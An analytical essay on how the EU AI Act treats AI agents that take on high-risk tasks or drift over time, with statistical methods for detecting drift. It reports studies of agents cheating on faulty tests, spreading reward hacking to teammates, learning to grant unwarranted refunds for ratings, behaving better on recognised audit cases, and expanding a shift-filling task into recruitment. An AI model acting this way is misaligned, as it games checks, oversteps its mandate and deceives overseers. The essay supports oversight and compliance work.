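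The provider may be the assistant's seller rather than the company that uses it, because under the European Commission's draft an assistant marketed for almost any use is high-risk from the start. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that "have not been classified" as high-risk, so if the seller had classified its assistant correctly, a company that used it to rank candidates would be only a deployer. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask whether products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because users can apply them to anything.

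The European Commission gives an example of a convincing exclusion under the rules on elections. It says a general-purpose chatbot stays outside the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. An assistant that declined to rank job candidates would presumably be in a similar position. A seller that credibly excludes such uses moves the risk of becoming a provider from itself to its customers.

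### Systems that work together

The European Commission's draft discusses agents mainly as linked parts of a system. Under paragraph 75, parts that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company could not avoid the rules by having one agent extract facts from CVs, another score them and a third sort the scores. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a practitioner who calls this a "particularly helpful signal" as agents become more common.

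Paragraph 90 of the draft is broader. It removes the exemption from a system that does only minor work if that system is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and it does not mention a high-risk purpose. Taken literally, this would make an interview scheduler high-risk as soon as a customer connected it to a general office agent, even if that agent never assessed a candidate. The Commission probably meant to repeat the rule in paragraph 75. The draft refers readers to paragraph 72, which is about something else, so this looks like loose drafting that the final version could correct.

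The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft in September.

The guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would have to cover who is responsible for a combination of systems. Schnurr considers this question unresolved, both for the companies that supply the parts and for the company that connects them. If a retailer deliberately connects three harmless tools to screen applicants, the retailer is fairly clearly responsible under Article 25(1)(c) because it gave the combination its purpose. It is much less clear who is responsible when an agent makes the connections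 itself.

### An agent that takes up a high-risk task by itself

Suppose the retailer also licenses a general-purpose office agent, whose seller excludes high-risk uses. The agent can read the shift rota, staff records and past job applications, and it can send email. A shop manager asks it to make sure that Saturday shifts are covered from next month. The agent takes these steps on its own:

1. It assigns shifts to workers who have marked themselves as available. Under the European Commission's draft, this is not a high-risk use, because availability is an objective criterion.
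2. More people are available than it needs on some Saturdays, so it looks up their punctuality records and picks the most punctual. It is now allocating work according to individual behaviour, which point 4(b) lists as high-risk.
3. Other shifts are still empty, so it searches the past applications, chooses eight people who look suitable and emails them about a job. This is recruitment under point 4(a).

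The manager asked only for full shifts. A scheduling product sold to rank workers by punctuality would clearly be high-risk, and the Commission's draft includes a very similar example. But neither the seller nor the retailer chose that use for the office agent. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks how the Commission would divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company in whose environment it acts.

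An AI agent cannot become the provider, because Article 25 applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, meaning people and organisations that can hold legal duties.

### Whether a purpose can change when nobody states a new one

The Act's definitions suggest that what the agent does on a Saturday rota cannot change its intended purpose, because the provider specifies that purpose. Use outside the intended purpose can be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can result from human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" (Article 3(13), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text). An agent that draws on a staff database might fit that description. But the duty in Article 9 to plan for such misuse applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so a seller whose product is not high-risk has no duty under that article even if the agent's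 behaviour counts as misuse.

However, Article 25(1)(c) covers deployers that modify a system's purpose, so the definition cannot be limited to the original provider's words. A deployer rarely publishes instructions or sales material, so its purpose has to be inferred at least partly from what it does. The European Commission also looks beyond explicit statements and judges a provider by its overall presentation of a product.

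The most defensible reading is that a purpose changes only through somebody's choice, but that the choice need not be a statement. In the Saturday case, there are three places to look for one:

- **The seller's marketing.** If the seller had advertised the agent as able to "run your back office" and supplied a ready-made connection to staff records, the high-risk use would arguably have been part of its purpose from the start. Nothing would have changed, and the seller would be the provider.
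- **The retailer's permissions.** Giving the agent access to punctuality records and past applications is a deliberate act. It is weak evidence if the agent got the same access as every office program, and stronger if someone opened those files to help it fill shifts.
- **The retailer's reaction.** Once a manager sees that the agent has been choosing workers by punctuality and lets it continue, the retailer has adopted the use. From then on, it is hard to describe the use as nobody's choice.

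Under this reading, if the seller consistently excluded such uses and the retailer did not know about them, nobody was the provider of a high-risk system during the first few weeks, even though the agent was already passing over workers because of their records. Closing this gap would mean holding someone responsible for a use they neither chose nor knew about. The seller is the better candidate if the use was easy to foresee, because it can test what its agent does with a vague goal and a full set of office tools, but the retailer is if it gave the agent unusual access.

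Either of them could prevent much of the problem using ordinary software. If the agent cannot open staff records or past applications without a person's approval, it has to stop after the first step and report that some shifts are still empty. The manager can then decide whether to give it access, and that decision is recorded with a name and date, whereas the new use would otherwise have emerged unnoticed. This works less well when the sensitive information is scattered through ordinary files. An agent barred from the punctuality records might still find the same complaints about late arrivals in the shop manager's email.

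## Agents that change without an update

The office agent took up a new task without anyone releasing a new version. An agent can also change while doing the same task, for example if the screening agent began to score the same application differently. A lasting shift of this kind is called behavioural drift, which is distinct from the random variation in a language model's output between runs.

### Memory

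The best-studied cause is memory. The model stays the same, but it works from more stored text each month.

The effect is hard to measure because the agent's work changes as well. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on the old mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information, mounted up over 1,867 emails. So did those from a copy of the agent with no memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

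To separate the two causes, they fed an agent a growing share of a stream of routine work, froze its memory every 200 interactions, and gave it the same 40 test requests each time. They counted a failure only if the agent's answer was unsafe, the same model answered safely without memory, and the unsafe content came from the memory. On two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, memory designs that search widely through old records reached failure rates of roughly 30% to 50%. A design that keeps only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, regardless of how long the history was. These rates come from requests that had caused at least one design to fail in a pilot run, so they do not estimate how often deployed agents fail. With randomly chosen requests, failure rates were lower but also rose as the history grew.

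Some of the failures came from summaries. In one case, the agent had processed two emails about severance pay, which offered £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The agent summarised them in its memory as "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same process over a longer period, in which the agent summarises its own summaries and loses some detail each time.

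Newer models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested assistants for software developers, running on models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes in memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the notes grew longer. The platform also mattered, with GPT-5.4 reaching a failure rate of 10% on one and 30% on the other.

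The closest experiment on recruitment is by Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*. They simulated 1,000 recruiters, gave an agent a memory of each recruiter's past shortlists, and had it find and rank 20 candidates for each job. They calculated the share of a reader's attention that would go to women, giving more weight to higher places on the list. In one test they made the search return ten men and ten women, which gave women 47% or 48% of the attention. After the agent re-ranked the list using its memory, women's share was 42% for recruiters who had tended to pick men and 60% for those who had tended to pick women.

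A vendor still has a good reason to add such a memory, because it also brought the lists closer to the recruiters' earlier choices. Gharat and colleagues argue that each new shortlist would feed back into the memory and entrench the skew, but they did not run the agent long enough to measure this.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. In up to 30% of the exchanges, the user added a prejudiced aside to a question, such as blaming a setback at work on a group of people. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers froze the memory and asked the agent to score people who differed only in the group they belonged to. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and one common memory system, the spread between groups (the standard deviation of their average scores) had grown by 5.65 points on a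 100-point scale after 80 exchanges. The spread barely changed with GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Prejudice about one trait also tended to spread to others, and bias rose in about 70% of the pairings they tested.

The researchers supplied the prejudice in that study, so it does not show how often real recruiters would do so. But a recruiter who believes that older staff leave sooner might only have to mention this for an agent to agree. *Recalling Too Well* tested three memory systems and found that, on science questions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) was two to four times as common with them as with an ordinary chat history.

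### Tools, outside services and the hosted model

The screening agent has three tools and cannot add more. Other agents can write small programs and save them for reuse, or download tools from the internet. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to build a tool, and the second made it risky to reuse that tool without care. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate demonstration, an agent built a tool that hides names and phone numbers in customer records, then used it on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

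The results were worse for downloaded tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most careful of six models refused only 7% of the 371 samples. When told to check for safety first, that model refused 69%. The models date from 2025, and current ones may be much better at spotting malicious code. Even so, each tool an agent keeps changes what it can do next time.

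A change to an outside service can alter an agent's results even if the agent gains nothing new. After an update by its maker, the retailer's database might return only the first page of each CV, and the agent would then miss the earlier experience of applicants with long careers.

The language model may also change, because the vendor runs it on the supplier's servers. A contract for one fixed version helps, but the supplier could still alter the safety filters around the model or the software that runs it. In Schnurr's recruitment case, the vendor deploys the new model, so it knows about the change. If the supplier made a change without telling the vendor, the vendor's own files would still be the same as in January. The memory experiments don't measure the effect of such changes, because they deliberately hold the model fixed.

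### Feedback from the agent's own results

Some agents save the actions that led to good results and look them up when a similar case arises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests this behavior as "memory misevolution", following Shao and colleagues, who coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong.

In one of their experiments, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests and stored the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that, a few rounds earlier, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. In another experiment, a coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. When it could see those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code,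 down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

The screening agent could pick up a similar habit. If it records which shortlists recruiters approve without changes, it may learn to put forward the candidates whom recruiters approve fastest. In the refund case, a single event was enough to change the agent, which suggests that a monthly test could detect such a change weeks late.

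### Influence from other agents

Agents that share files can affect one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, but agents could report the fault instead.

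When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

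It is less clear whether this influence lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly vanished (39% against 32%), and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Behavior that ends with the session hardly counts as drift, unless the shared record keeps restarting it.

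The experiments have other limits that matter for recruitment. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, a vendor that tests one copy of its agent by itself could miss how ten copies behave when they share a file of approved shortlists.

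### Three classes of change in use

Nannini and colleagues sort these changes into three classes, according to how the Act would probably treat them.

**Anticipated adaptation** covers choosing tools from a documented list, looking things up in a database, and learning from the conversation within one session. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. The screening agent adapts this way when it reads a new application, or narrows its search after a recruiter says "only the Leeds shop today".

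**Continued learning** means that the system updates its model or decision boundaries from data it receives during use. This may count as a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered it. The screening agent does not learn this way as released. If a version adjusted its scoring model every night to match the recruiters' decisions, the vendor would need the kind of plan that Article 43(4) allows.

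**Emergent drift** covers changes the provider did not anticipate: new ways of combining tools, uses beyond the documented ones, strategies for avoiding oversight, and memory that gradually shifts how the agent works. The screening agent's notes file belongs here. The vendor knew the file would fill up, but tested the agent only with the file empty.

The classes are useful, but they mix how a change comes about with whether the provider assessed it. The second question matters more under Article 3(23). If the vendor had tested the agent in January with a thousand realistic notes and had limited what it could write down, the same memory would count as anticipated adaptation instead of emergent drift. Learning within a session is familiar, but it can also be harmful. Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of text they read during a single task. A vendor that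 had tested its agent only in isolation could not claim to have anticipated this change.

### Whether drift is a change to the system

Emergent drift can be a substantial modification only if it is "a change to an AI system". A vendor could argue that it is not, because Article 25 refers to a company that *makes* a substantial modification, and in ordinary language a modification is something that somebody does. Older product law supports the same argument. Nannini and colleagues observe that the *Blue Guide*'s test for modified software suits a separate event such as a new release, while drift is continuous. The test also requires someone to supply the product again or put it into service, but an agent that drifts has never left the retailer's computers. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

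The Act's own wording favours the opposite view:

- Article 3(23) refers to a change without saying who causes it, and Recital 128 applies whenever a change "occurs".
- Article 43(4) exempts certain changes to systems that continue to learn. Such systems change by themselves, so the exemption would have no purpose if only a person's act could count.
- Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A company hardly needs a log to discover that it has released an update.

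These arguments seem stronger, and Article 25 fits with them fairly easily. It covers when responsibility moves to a new company, so it applies only if someone made the modification. If nobody did, responsibility for the new assessment stays with the original provider. The outcome might differ if the retailer's HR department deliberately filled the notes file with its own hiring rules, because the retailer would then have made the change itself.

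A gradual change is hard to date. The most practical answer is to compare the agent with the assessed baseline at intervals, and to treat the modification as having happened by the first test whose results no longer fit the January evidence. This requires a statistical method for telling drift from chance.

### Whether memory belongs to the system

The vendor can also argue that the notes are input data, which the Act defines as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output. The model reads the notes in much the same way as it reads a CV. If the notes are only input, the agent in June is the same agent as in January, with different input.

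An agent's note differs from a CV because it affects the scores of all later applicants, while a CV affects only one applicant's score. If the vendor added "Prefer people who can work weekends" to the agent's instructions, that would clearly change the system. If the agent writes the same sentence in its notes, the model also receives it at the start of every session, and the scores will probably move in the same direction.

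Researchers also treat memory as a component of the agent. Shao and colleagues divide an agent into four parts that can each evolve: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat the agent's answer as depending on both the request and the material the agent retrieves from memory. The vendor also listed the notes file in its assessed baseline.

A reasonable test is to count stored material as part of the system if it persists from one task to the next and affects how the agent treats other people. By this test, the notes, saved tools and summaries of past shortlists are part of the system. The day's applications are input, and so are web search results unless the agent saves them.

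Under so broad a test, the system would change every day, but a change alone has no consequence under Article 3(23). For example, a note that the Leeds shop has moved to another street changes the system but does not affect its compliance.

### Drift that modifies and drift that breaches

An agent can also stop meeting the requirements without changing. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. If the retailer begins to attract different applicants, the same agent may become less accurate, just as the memoryless Enron agent produced more unsafe replies when its emails changed. The system may then be in breach even though there is no identifiable modification.

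| What happens after January | Is the system itself different? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notes that a shop has moved | Yes, in its memory | Neither a substantial modification nor a breach |
| Notes about weekend work cut older applicants' selection ratio from 0.97 to 0.80 | Yes, in its memory | A substantial modification if unplanned, and possibly a breach |
| The supplier alters the hosted model, and accuracy on the fixed test falls from 86% to 78% | Yes, in its model | A substantial modification if unplanned, and possibly a breach |
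| The retailer's database starts to leave out the second page of each CV | Arguably not, since the connection is the same and only the data differs | Possibly a breach |
| Applicants change, and accuracy on real applications falls to 78% | No | Possibly a breach |

The distinction affects the remedy, because a breach calls for a repair and a substantial modification calls for a new conformity assessment. In the case of the notes about weekend work, the vendor could return the agent to the state it assessed in January by emptying the file. The vendor would then presumably not need a new assessment to keep using the agent, though the agent would still have ranked people for some weeks in a state that nobody had assessed. Emptying the file would not address a change in the applicants.

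Rerunning the fixed test applications helps to show whether worse results come from the system or from something outside it. If the June agent's results on the 1,000 test applications match January's but its results on real applicants have worsened, the cause is probably outside the system. The vendor has to run this test with the June notes in place, because a fresh copy without them would not show whether they had changed the agent's results.

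### The argument that untraceable agents cannot comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A provider may release a high-risk system only after showing that it meets the requirements, several of which apply for as long as the system is in use.
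2. An agent's behaviour can leave the range that the provider assessed, even if nobody updates it.
3. If the provider cannot trace such drift, it cannot tell a real shift from normal variation, and so cannot know whether the agent is still within that range.
4. A provider that cannot know this does not meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, or the duty to monitor the system after release.
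5. High-risk agents with untraceable drift therefore cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

The first premise restates the Act. Writing in April, Nannini and colleagues described the requirements as already binding, but the requirements do not yet bind recruitment systems. The experiments support the second premise well, at least for agents with long memories. The third is close to a definition of "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues explain it as an engineering problem. Unless the provider saves the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed times and can replay them, they write, "drift and variance become indistinguishable".

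The argument depends most on the fourth premise. An agent that nobody can trace might still rank applicants well, but product-safety law requires the provider to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that doesn't know whether its agent complies cannot honestly declare that it does. The premise is weakest for accuracy, which a vendor can measure by sampling without tracing causes, and strongest for logging, because records that cannot be used to identify a modification fail one of the purposes that Article 12 gives them.

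The conclusion is also limited to agents whose drift is untraceable. To apply to most agents, it would need the further premise that providers have no adequate way to trace drift. Nannini and colleagues come close to claiming this in a footnote, where they write that tools for evaluating drift in systems of several agents have not yet been published. That may be right for large groups of agents that write to each other's files, but it is much less convincing for the screening agent, which has one notes file, three tools and a fixed set of test applications.

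### Three objections

Nannini and colleagues do not claim that adaptive agents are unlawful, and their first class consists of lawful adaptation. A provider would therefore not rebut them by replying that the Act was written with adaptive systems in mind, as its rule on systems that continue to learn confirms. Drift that the provider cannot even detect is almost the opposite of a change it assessed in advance.

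A better objection is that several of the duties require only what is appropriate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 12 a degree of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues themselves note that Article 14 requires the means for people to intervene only as far as this is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider may therefore not have to explain every change in a score. For the screening agent, a weekly test with the current notes and a record of each new note might well be enough. But no tracing at all seems hard to justify as appropriate for a system that helps decide who gets a job interview.

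The most practical objection is that a vendor can limit how far an agent drifts. In tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the failure rate stayed nearly flat when memory kept only recent material. The vendor could empty the notes every month, let the agent record only facts about shops and schedules, or require a person to approve each note. Ordinary software permissions already stop the agent from adding tools. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running long-lived agents that only adds to memory, never overwriting it, and keeps full records so that an operator can reconstruct past decisions.

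Controls that rely on another model are less dependable. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% or more of the failures, but judging from its other scores, about half of its alarms were false. When Ma and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, label biased memories, bias grew about half as much. Using a much smaller model for the labeling made the bias slightly worse with one memory system.

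This objection is largely right, but it offers a way to comply more than it refutes the argument. If a vendor restricts its agent's memory and tools, most of the drift becomes traceable and the argument no longer applies to that agent. However, the agent then learns less about what recruiters want, and the restrictions cover only the parts that the vendor controls. Those parts exclude the supplier's hosted model and any other system that feeds the agent data.

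### One update, four hospital systems

Schnurr's hospital case shows how a change to one system can affect another connected to it. The planned recalibration of the surgical risk score is probably not a substantial modification, but it can disrupt the ward alarm, which relies on the score and reacts to smaller changes in patients with a high one.

The full case has two more systems, so four vendors' products work in a chain. An anaesthesia adviser suggests doses during the operation and is more cautious with patients who have high scores. A bed planner uses the alarm's predictions to help allocate intensive-care beds and plan discharges. Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably by itself.

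Suppose the old version of the risk score overestimated the risk for patients over eighty. It gave a typical patient of that age a 6% risk of dying, while the new version gives a more accurate 4%. The ward alarm treats anyone at 5% or above as high-risk and is more sensitive for them. Its vendor tested that cut-off with the old scores, so patients over eighty had the more sensitive alarm throughout the tests. The update makes the ward less safe for these patients, even though their scores are more accurate. They now get the less sensitive alarm, the anaesthesia adviser becomes less cautious with them, and the bed planner may receive its warnings later.

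The ward alarm has not changed, because the score is an input to it. It may still breach Article 15, which requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies that arise from interaction with other systems. Its vendor has no obvious way of finding out, since its own product is the same as before.

The hospital may not be able to treat the whole chain as one modified system, because the Commission's draft guidelines combine components that together serve one high-risk purpose, and these four products have separate purposes, vendors and assessments. Schnurr leaves open how substantial modification should work when the risk comes from the interaction between products, but points to two provisions that may help. The first, Article 25(4), deals with written agreements with component suppliers, and may not cover the risk score's vendor if the hospital connected the two products itself. The second,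 Article 72, requires post-market monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems.

The alarm's vendor could act on that duty without waiting for guidance. It could record the range and distribution of the risk scores it used to test its product, and have the software warn the hospital when incoming scores no longer match them. In this example, the share of patients over eighty who score above the 5% line would fall sharply within days of the update. The first vendor could tell its customers in advance how the scores will change, but only the hospital knows which other products use them.

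## Telling drift from random variation

A warning that incoming scores no longer match the tested ones is useful only if the software can tell a real shift from ordinary variation. An agent's vendor has the same problem with its own product. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same question even when its model, instructions and memory have not changed. If the screening agent puts a strong applicant near the bottom one day in June, that ranking alone is not evidence of drift. Drift is a change in how often the agent does something, measured over many cases.

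### How much an unchanged agent varies

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured this variation in recruitment. They had several models score the same 572 CVs seven times, averaged the scores to find the top five candidates for each job, and counted how many of those five each run left out. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18.3%, or about one candidate per shortlist, and GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6%, or about one and a half. Their classifications of whether a candidate fitted the job changed in only 1.7% and 5.6% of cases, respectively. Shortlists vary more because many candidates near the cut-off have almost the same score.

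This noise can look like bias. When the researchers added a name or a demographic detail to a CV, GPT-6 Luna dropped between 24.5% and 50% of its original top-five candidates, depending on the group. An auditor who ran the test once might report severe discrimination, but rerunning the unchanged CVs changed the top five by a similar amount. Ul Haq and colleagues point out that this similarity does not show that the model is fair, because noise on that scale can also hide a real bias.

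Noise varies widely between systems. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that scores changed by less than one point on average between runs. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some AI screeners gave identical résumés almost the same ratings, while one model's ratings of a single résumé had a standard deviation of 29.5% of their mean. A vendor therefore has to measure its own agent's noise rather than use a figure from another agent.

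### Choosing metrics and recording a baseline

Each metric should correspond to something in the January assessment, since a shift in anything else is weak evidence about compliance. For the screening agent, the list might begin like this:

| Part of the assessed baseline | Metric |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Share of the fixed test applications that the agent scores correctly |
| Consistency (Article 15) | Share of the shortlist that changes when the agent repeats the same applications |
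| Differences between groups (Article 10) | Ratio of the selection rates of applicants over and under fifty |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Share of shortlists that recruiters change before approving them |
| Intended purpose | Share of tasks that concern anything other than entry-level shop jobs |

The wording of an agent's answers is a poor metric for drift. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six rather old models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same results. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 across runs, and the inputs to those calls scored 0.69. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. The agents got 90.2% of runs right when the order of tool calls was steady and 61.2% when it was not. Variation in the inputs did not predict failure.

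Yagubyan concludes that testers should watch the sequence of tools an agent uses. That works for an agent that books meetings, but it would miss the main risk with the screening agent. When the screening agent records a score, it passes that score to a tool as one of the details, so a vendor that treated variation in the details as harmless would ignore variation in the ranking.

The baseline has to include how much results vary between runs as well as their average. In January the vendor could run its 1,000 test applications ten times and keep every result by applicant, along with the model version, instructions and notes file behind it. If an AI judge marks some of the results, its marking adds more variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates the two sources. Across three complete repeats of a set of tasks, the agents' success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points with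 GPT-5.4 and 0.70 with Kimi 2.6. When the judge marked the same recorded runs three times, the success rates still had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. If the vendor keeps the January runs, it can have the judge mark them again in June to check whether the judge, rather than the agent, has drifted.

The vendor then samples again at fixed intervals, in the same way but with the current notes in place, and compares the results with January's. It should set the alarm threshold before it sees the new results.

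### From 30% to 34%

Say the agent shortlisted 300 of 1,000 real applicants in the baseline month and 340 of 1,000 in a later month. The usual way to compare two such rates is the two-proportion test:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both months together, which is 0.32. The denominator, called the standard error, is the typical size of a difference due to chance. If nothing has changed, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so many testers use those values as the alarm thresholds.

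| Applicants in each month | Standard error | z | Chance of so large a difference without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0209 | 1.92 | About 5.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.0093 | 4.29 | About 0.002% |

The shift is four percentage points in both rows, but only the larger sample triggers the alarm. The smaller sample does not show that the agent is stable, because a vendor with 1,000 applicants a month would miss a true change from 30% to 34% about half the time.

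For this reason, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for tests of agents: pass, fail and inconclusive. An agent fails only if the decline is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum size that the tester chose beforehand. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios therefore takes 5,000 runs, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents at $5 to $15 a run. Even 100 runs per scenario may be too few here, since the standard formula for comparing two samples, with the same error rates, gives about 320 applicants per period to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. Sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

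The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Running 100 applications ten times each gives a better estimate of the agent's noise, but the sample still contains only 100 applicants. If one recruiter's remark enters the notes on a Monday, it may move every score that week in the same direction, and the test then overstates how certain the result is.

### Separating the agent from its applicants

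A significant rise to 34% could simply mean that better people applied. Rerunning the fixed test applications rules that out, and it also permits a sharper test. Applicants whose result stayed the same carry no information about a change, so the vendor can look only at those who moved:

z = (joined − left) / √(joined + left)

In January the agent shortlisted 298 of the 1,000 fixed applications. If 60 applicants have since joined the list and 20 have left it, the total is now 338 and z is 40/√80, or about 4.5. The two-proportion test would give only 1.9 for the same totals. Noise reduces this advantage. If 150 had joined and 110 had left, the net change would still be 40, but z would fall to 2.5.

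The agent may recognise a fixed set of test cases, which is not a risk with real applicants. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers a system that fails in 6% of real cases, against a limit of 5%, but recognises every test case and fails 60% less often on those. It would have a 74% chance of passing an audit of 400 test cases, but only a 0.2% chance if the auditor drew the 400 cases at random from real work. The paper proposes that the auditor choose in advance which real cases to check, lock that choice with a cryptographic commitment so that nobody can see or alter it, and mark the cases afterwards.

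Even an agent that isn't scheming might write something about the test applications in its notes file and use it when it gets the same applications the next month. The vendor should therefore test a copy of the agent and discard whatever the copy writes. The vendor should also check a random sample of the agent's real decisions.

### Twenty metrics and one small group

A vendor that watches twenty metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will often raise an alarm when nothing has changed. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is

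1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With weekly tests, that means about one false alarm a week, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Metrics computed from the same applicants are not fully independent, so the true chance is somewhat different, but there would still be too many false alarms.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by twenty, so that each metric triggers an alarm only at the 0.25% level, or a z of about 3. This makes the test less sensitive, so with 1,000 applicants in each period, the shortlisting rate would have to move by about 6.3 points to trigger an alarm, instead of 4.1. Another approach is to keep the 5% threshold, retest any failing metric on a fresh sample, and act only if it fails again. This also lowers the false-alarm rate per metric to 0.25%. It requires few retests when most metrics are steady, but it also misses more real shifts.

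Drift is even harder to detect in small groups. In the earlier example, notes about weekend work cut the older applicants' selection ratio from 0.97 to 0.80. With 200 older applicants in each period and the rate for younger applicants steady at 30%, the number of older applicants shortlisted falls from 58 to 48. The two-proportion test gives a z of 1.1, far below the alarm threshold. On the fixed test set, where the vendor can count which applicants moved, the same fall would give a z of 2.7 if 12 left the shortlist and 2 joined, but 1.8 if 20 left and 10 joined, so random changes in the agent's decisions could still hide it.

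Waiting for more real applicants can take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 29% to 25% among older applicants, the vendor would need about 1,900 of them in each period, or nearly 10,000 applications if they make up 20% of applicants. deVadoss gives a more extreme case, in which a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of people, and 2% of the time for everyone else. This system would pass an audit of 400 random cases against a 5% limit 85% of the time. It would pass an audit of 1,600 almost every time, because the larger sample gives a more precise measure of the average, which hides the small group's failures. Checking the small group properly would take 312 of its members, or 31,200 cases drawn at random.

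The vendor can add 2,000 applications from older people to its fixed set and test that group directly, which is cheaper than drawing applications at random. But the vendor has to know in advance which groups to add, and combinations such as older women returning from a career break are easy to overlook.

### The Agent Stability Index

Some researchers would rather combine many metrics into one number. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the Agent Stability Index of Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*. It has twelve components, each scaled from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfectly stable:

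| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the details passed to them |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of hand-offs, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

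The agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems but 50.6% for drifting ones. Rath did not observe any deployed system, although the paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months, as if there had been field data. The results show what would happen if agents drifted as Rath modelled, but they are not evidence of how often or how fast real agents drift.

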